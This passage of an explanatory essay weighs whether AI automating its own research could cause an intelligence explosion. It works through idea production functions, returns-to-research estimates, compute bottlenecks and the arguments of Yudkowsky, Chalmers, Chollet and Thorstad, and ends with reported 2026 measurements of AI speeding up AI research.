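One objection is that the result depends on how progress is measured. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find if progress is measured as percentage growth, but asks why that should be the benchmark. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors added to a chip each year grew about three-million-fold. Researchers became about 160,000 times more productive measured by added transistors, and 18 times less productive measured by percentage growth. But percentage growth is the right measure here, because an explosion means that the growth rate keeps rising.

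Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that nobody should use total factor productivity to measure innovation. Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Their objection weakens the evidence about whole economies, but not the evidence from counting transistors.

Ideas could be getting harder to find for two reasons, and AI would help with only one of them. Researchers have more to learn before they reach the edge of their field, so they finish their doctorates later and work in larger teams. An AI that has read the whole literature avoids much of this burden. But researchers may also have made the easy discoveries already. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish live deeper and are harder to fool. He says this difficulty is part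 of the problem itself, so changing who does the research does not remove it.

### The idea production function

An *idea production function* combines these effects in one equation:

dA/dt = c × A^φ × L^λ.

Here dA/dt is the rate at which new ideas are found, A is the stock of ideas, L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up the search. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find ideas twice as fast. λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work, and it could be especially low for copies of one language model that keep having the same ideas. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones. It is higher if old ideas help researchers find new ones and lower if the easy ideas have already been found.

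Now suppose that AI systems do the research and that their ideas make AI more efficient. The same chips can then do the work of more researchers. If L is proportional to A, the equation becomes

dA/dt = constant × A^(φ + λ),

and each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − φ − λ) times as long as the one before. Growth accelerates if φ + λ is greater than 1. If the sum is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and if it is 0.8, each takes 1.15 times as long. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year.

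| φ + λ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a 1,000-fold increase | Time for a million-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 20 years | 101 years |

With a sum of 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. That is physically impossible, so the sum would have to fall at some point. Progress can be fast even with a sum below 1, and in this example a sum of 0.8 gives a thousandfold increase in 20 years. The first doubling takes a year in every row, but nobody can work out from the equation alone how long it would really take.

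The condition φ + λ > 1 is the same as saying that the ratio

r = λ / (1 − φ)

is greater than 1, as long as φ is below 1. When growth is steady, r is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort, so it can be estimated from history. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor numbers doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which makes r roughly 5. Ideas for better chips were getting harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to prevent an explosion if research effort had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip.

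For the US economy as a whole, by contrast, the growth rates that Agrawal and colleagues quote put r below 1. At those rates, total factor productivity doubled less than twice between 1920 and 2014, while the number of researchers doubled several times.

Growth could also speed up without this feedback, if research effort rose quickly for some other reason. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI does as much research as people, total effort would grow far faster than it does now. They expect this to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Their argument requires people or machines to keep making more chips and better algorithms, but it does not require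 r to be above 1.

They also consider a version in which research needs both cognitive labour (C) and physical inputs such as laboratories (P). Research effort is then C^γ × P^(1 − γ). If γ (gamma) is 0.6, roughly labour's share of income in many countries, a thousandfold increase in cognitive labour with no increase in physical inputs raises research effort only about 63-fold.

### Yudkowsky and Chalmers on reinvesting intelligence

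Yudkowsky calls the same problem "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much an AI can improve minds by spending its own intelligence on the task. He compares this reinvestment to the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to k new ones, counting neutrons that never split an atom because they escaped or another material absorbed them. Such a reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1.

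In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006 without the late ones, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky sketches three possibilities for AI:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Better minds become so hard to build that gains grow only as the logarithm of the work. A thousand units of work then produce a gain of about 7, and reinvesting those 7 adds less than 0.01.
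- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI joins a world economy that already reinvests what it learns, and growth speeds up gradually.
- **Explosion (k well above 1, with short delays).** An AI rewrites its software or gets hold of more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

A chip factory slows the reaction even if k is high, as the late neutrons do. If k stays constant, growth is exponential, which corresponds to φ + λ = 1. The comparison leaves out a more extreme kind of explosion, in which k rises or each round gets shorter.

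Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence for high returns. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently did not get exponentially harder to improve. He calls this argument "incredibly oversimplified". It also relies on evidence about natural selection, and the things that are hard for engineers may be different.

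The key assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers argues for in *The Singularity* (2010), is that an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each designer builds a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. But if each percentage gain is only nine-tenths of the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1%, and so on), intelligence never reaches three times its starting level.

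Chalmers's evidence is that small differences in ability seem to have large effects. Alan Turing was not enormously different from an average person, yet he designed a computer and the average person never does. Thorstad gives two good replies. First, the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the fiftieth generation. Second, intelligence is not the same as skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

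### The objections of Chollet and Thorstad

In a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, François Chollet argues that civilisation already improves itself by using its tools to make better tools, yet science has progressed at a roughly linear rate. He says that whenever one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks, and that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

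*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) is Yudkowsky's point-by-point answer to Chollet. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster while their computers stay the same. He guesses that they would make progress about 50 times faster, and that computers a thousand times faster would speed up today's researchers at most fivefold. If he is right, the speed of researchers' brains is a serious bottleneck on AI progress.

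Under these guesses, a thousandfold increase in effort produces a 50-fold gain, so λ is about 0.57. Growth would then accelerate only if φ were above 0.43, which is a demanding condition, and the thought experiment provides no evidence about φ.

Chollet also claims that no complex real-world system grows exponentially by improving itself. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky points to world economic output, which has grown this way for a long time. This refutes the claim as Chollet states it, but much of that growth came from a rising population with more and more researchers. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hold back a single unified AI.

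Chollet also argues that greater intelligence must bring little extra power, because people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that the same reasoning would prove that humans can't build rockets, because the smartest chimpanzees can't. His reply works because differences within a species don't limit differences between kinds of mind.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) analyzes growth using Nick Bostrom's formula, in which a system's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. If resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is linear, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Benthall admits that this is not decisive, since he does not measure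 how quickly resistance rises.

Thorstad's paper is the most thorough statement of the sceptical case. He gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow explosively:

1. An extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas get harder to find.
3. One bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process.
4. Resources and the laws of physics set limits.
5. Intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power.

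He cites a 1960 model of world population to show how badly a forecast of explosive growth can fail. The model fitted past numbers well and implied that the population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and there are now about 8 billion people.

The second reason does not rule out accelerating growth. Ideas get harder to find whenever φ is below 1, but a large enough λ can outweigh this, as the figures for Moore's law show. The fourth reason is certainly true eventually, but it matters how far away the limits are, because AI could improve a thousandfold before reaching them, and that would still change the world.

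To support his fifth reason, Thorstad cites work showing that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. That conclusion depends partly on the scale used to measure the gains. Chess ratings, for example, are designed so that every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a better measure of intelligence. This is a fair request, because without one nobody can say whether intelligence is exploding.

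His first reason remains strong. Someone who predicts sustained acceleration needs evidence about the returns to research, and the most relevant evidence comes from AI itself.

### Estimates for AI software

Better AI software can make the feedback loop work without new factories. If researchers halve the computing needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many of them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the most detailed study so far of the returns to software research is by Ege Erdil and colleagues. They found that r, which measures these returns, may be high enough for growth to accelerate, but that the evidence is not conclusive.

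*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives two reasons why the estimates are so uncertain. First, the estimates measure how much less computing it takes to train a system of a given quality. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing needed to use a system after training, and nobody knows whether returns are similar for that computing. Second, economists have tested equations of this kind only on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

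Another difficulty is that computing power grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from larger computers. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and fairly small gains when it uses little. If better software depends on more chips in this way, researchers with a fixed number of chips would make slower progress than the historical figures suggest.

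### Whether computing power for experiments runs out

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to think of them. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how easily extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. Suppose that cognitive labour increases a thousandfold, computing power for experiments stays the same, and both start out equally important. In the standard formula, research output then rises as follows:

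| σ | Relationship between thinking and computing | Rise in research output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Each can largely replace the other | 266 times |
| 1 | Each can partly replace the other | 32 times |
| 0.5 | Each is of little use without the other | 2 times |
| 0 | Research needs them in fixed proportions | None |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ from data on AI companies using two models, which gave opposite results. In the basic model, computing and labour are strong substitutes, so AI could keep improving itself without more chips. The other model includes the growing amount of computing needed for experiments on the most advanced systems. It puts σ close to zero, which means that more thinking alone achieves almost nothing. The data on computing and wages were limited, and the researchers plan randomised trials to improve the estimate.

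The dispute is partly about whether small experiments predict what will work in large systems. If they do, AI researchers can test thousands of ideas with little computing power. But a small experiment would have made the transformer look only slightly useful. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several ways round this problem. Researchers could get better at predicting large results from small ones, use better software to reduce the computation each experiment needs, choose approaches that need less computation, or find improvements by reasoning alone. A more intelligent researcher would probably be better at all of these, so a σ estimated from human researchers may be too low for a superintelligence.

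Tasks that only people can do are another possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes gains in efficiency, which let the same chips do more of the work that AI can already do, from gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that still need a human. Like slow experiments, the tasks left to people limit how much faster research can get, however efficient the AI becomes. Gains in capability raise that limit. The paper leaves the computing needed for experiments to later work, so it does not settle the dispute about σ.

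### Measured speed-ups in 2026

By 2026, AI companies had some direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up their own research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes an October report in which Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The company credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

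AI may have contributed to progress even if the rate stayed steady. Moore's law also looked steady for decades, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. If improvements to AI are getting harder to find, help from AI may be keeping the index rising at the same pace. To separate the two effects, a company would need to know how quickly its researchers would have progressed without AI.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind's AI development, gave a different impression the following month. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The company may have changed its mind as newer systems did more of the work. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence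 than a measurement, and AI can be a major factor in progress without making it faster than before.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved toward expecting faster change. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, moved his forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update changed little.

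In November the group sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

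If that estimate is right, it is important evidence that AI can do useful research on AI. It is not yet evidence that r is above 1, because a single speed-up could occur whether or not r is above 1. If φ + λ were 1.2, the fourth doubling would take about two-thirds as long as the first, and if it were 0.8, the fourth would take about one and a half times as long. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to measure several doublings while holding computing power constant or adjusting for it.

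All these measurements concern research on AI, where a discovery can add to the effort behind the next one. A more efficient language model lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which a new lung drug doesn't do. Other fields would benefit from the extra AI researchers, though by different amounts. Returns to research were high for transistors but have been falling for decades in medicine, where clinical trials also take years.

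Discoveries also add to economic growth only once people use them. Oettl notes that factories gained little at first when owners replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came 30 to 40 years after the technology appeared, once owners had rebuilt factories around many small motors.
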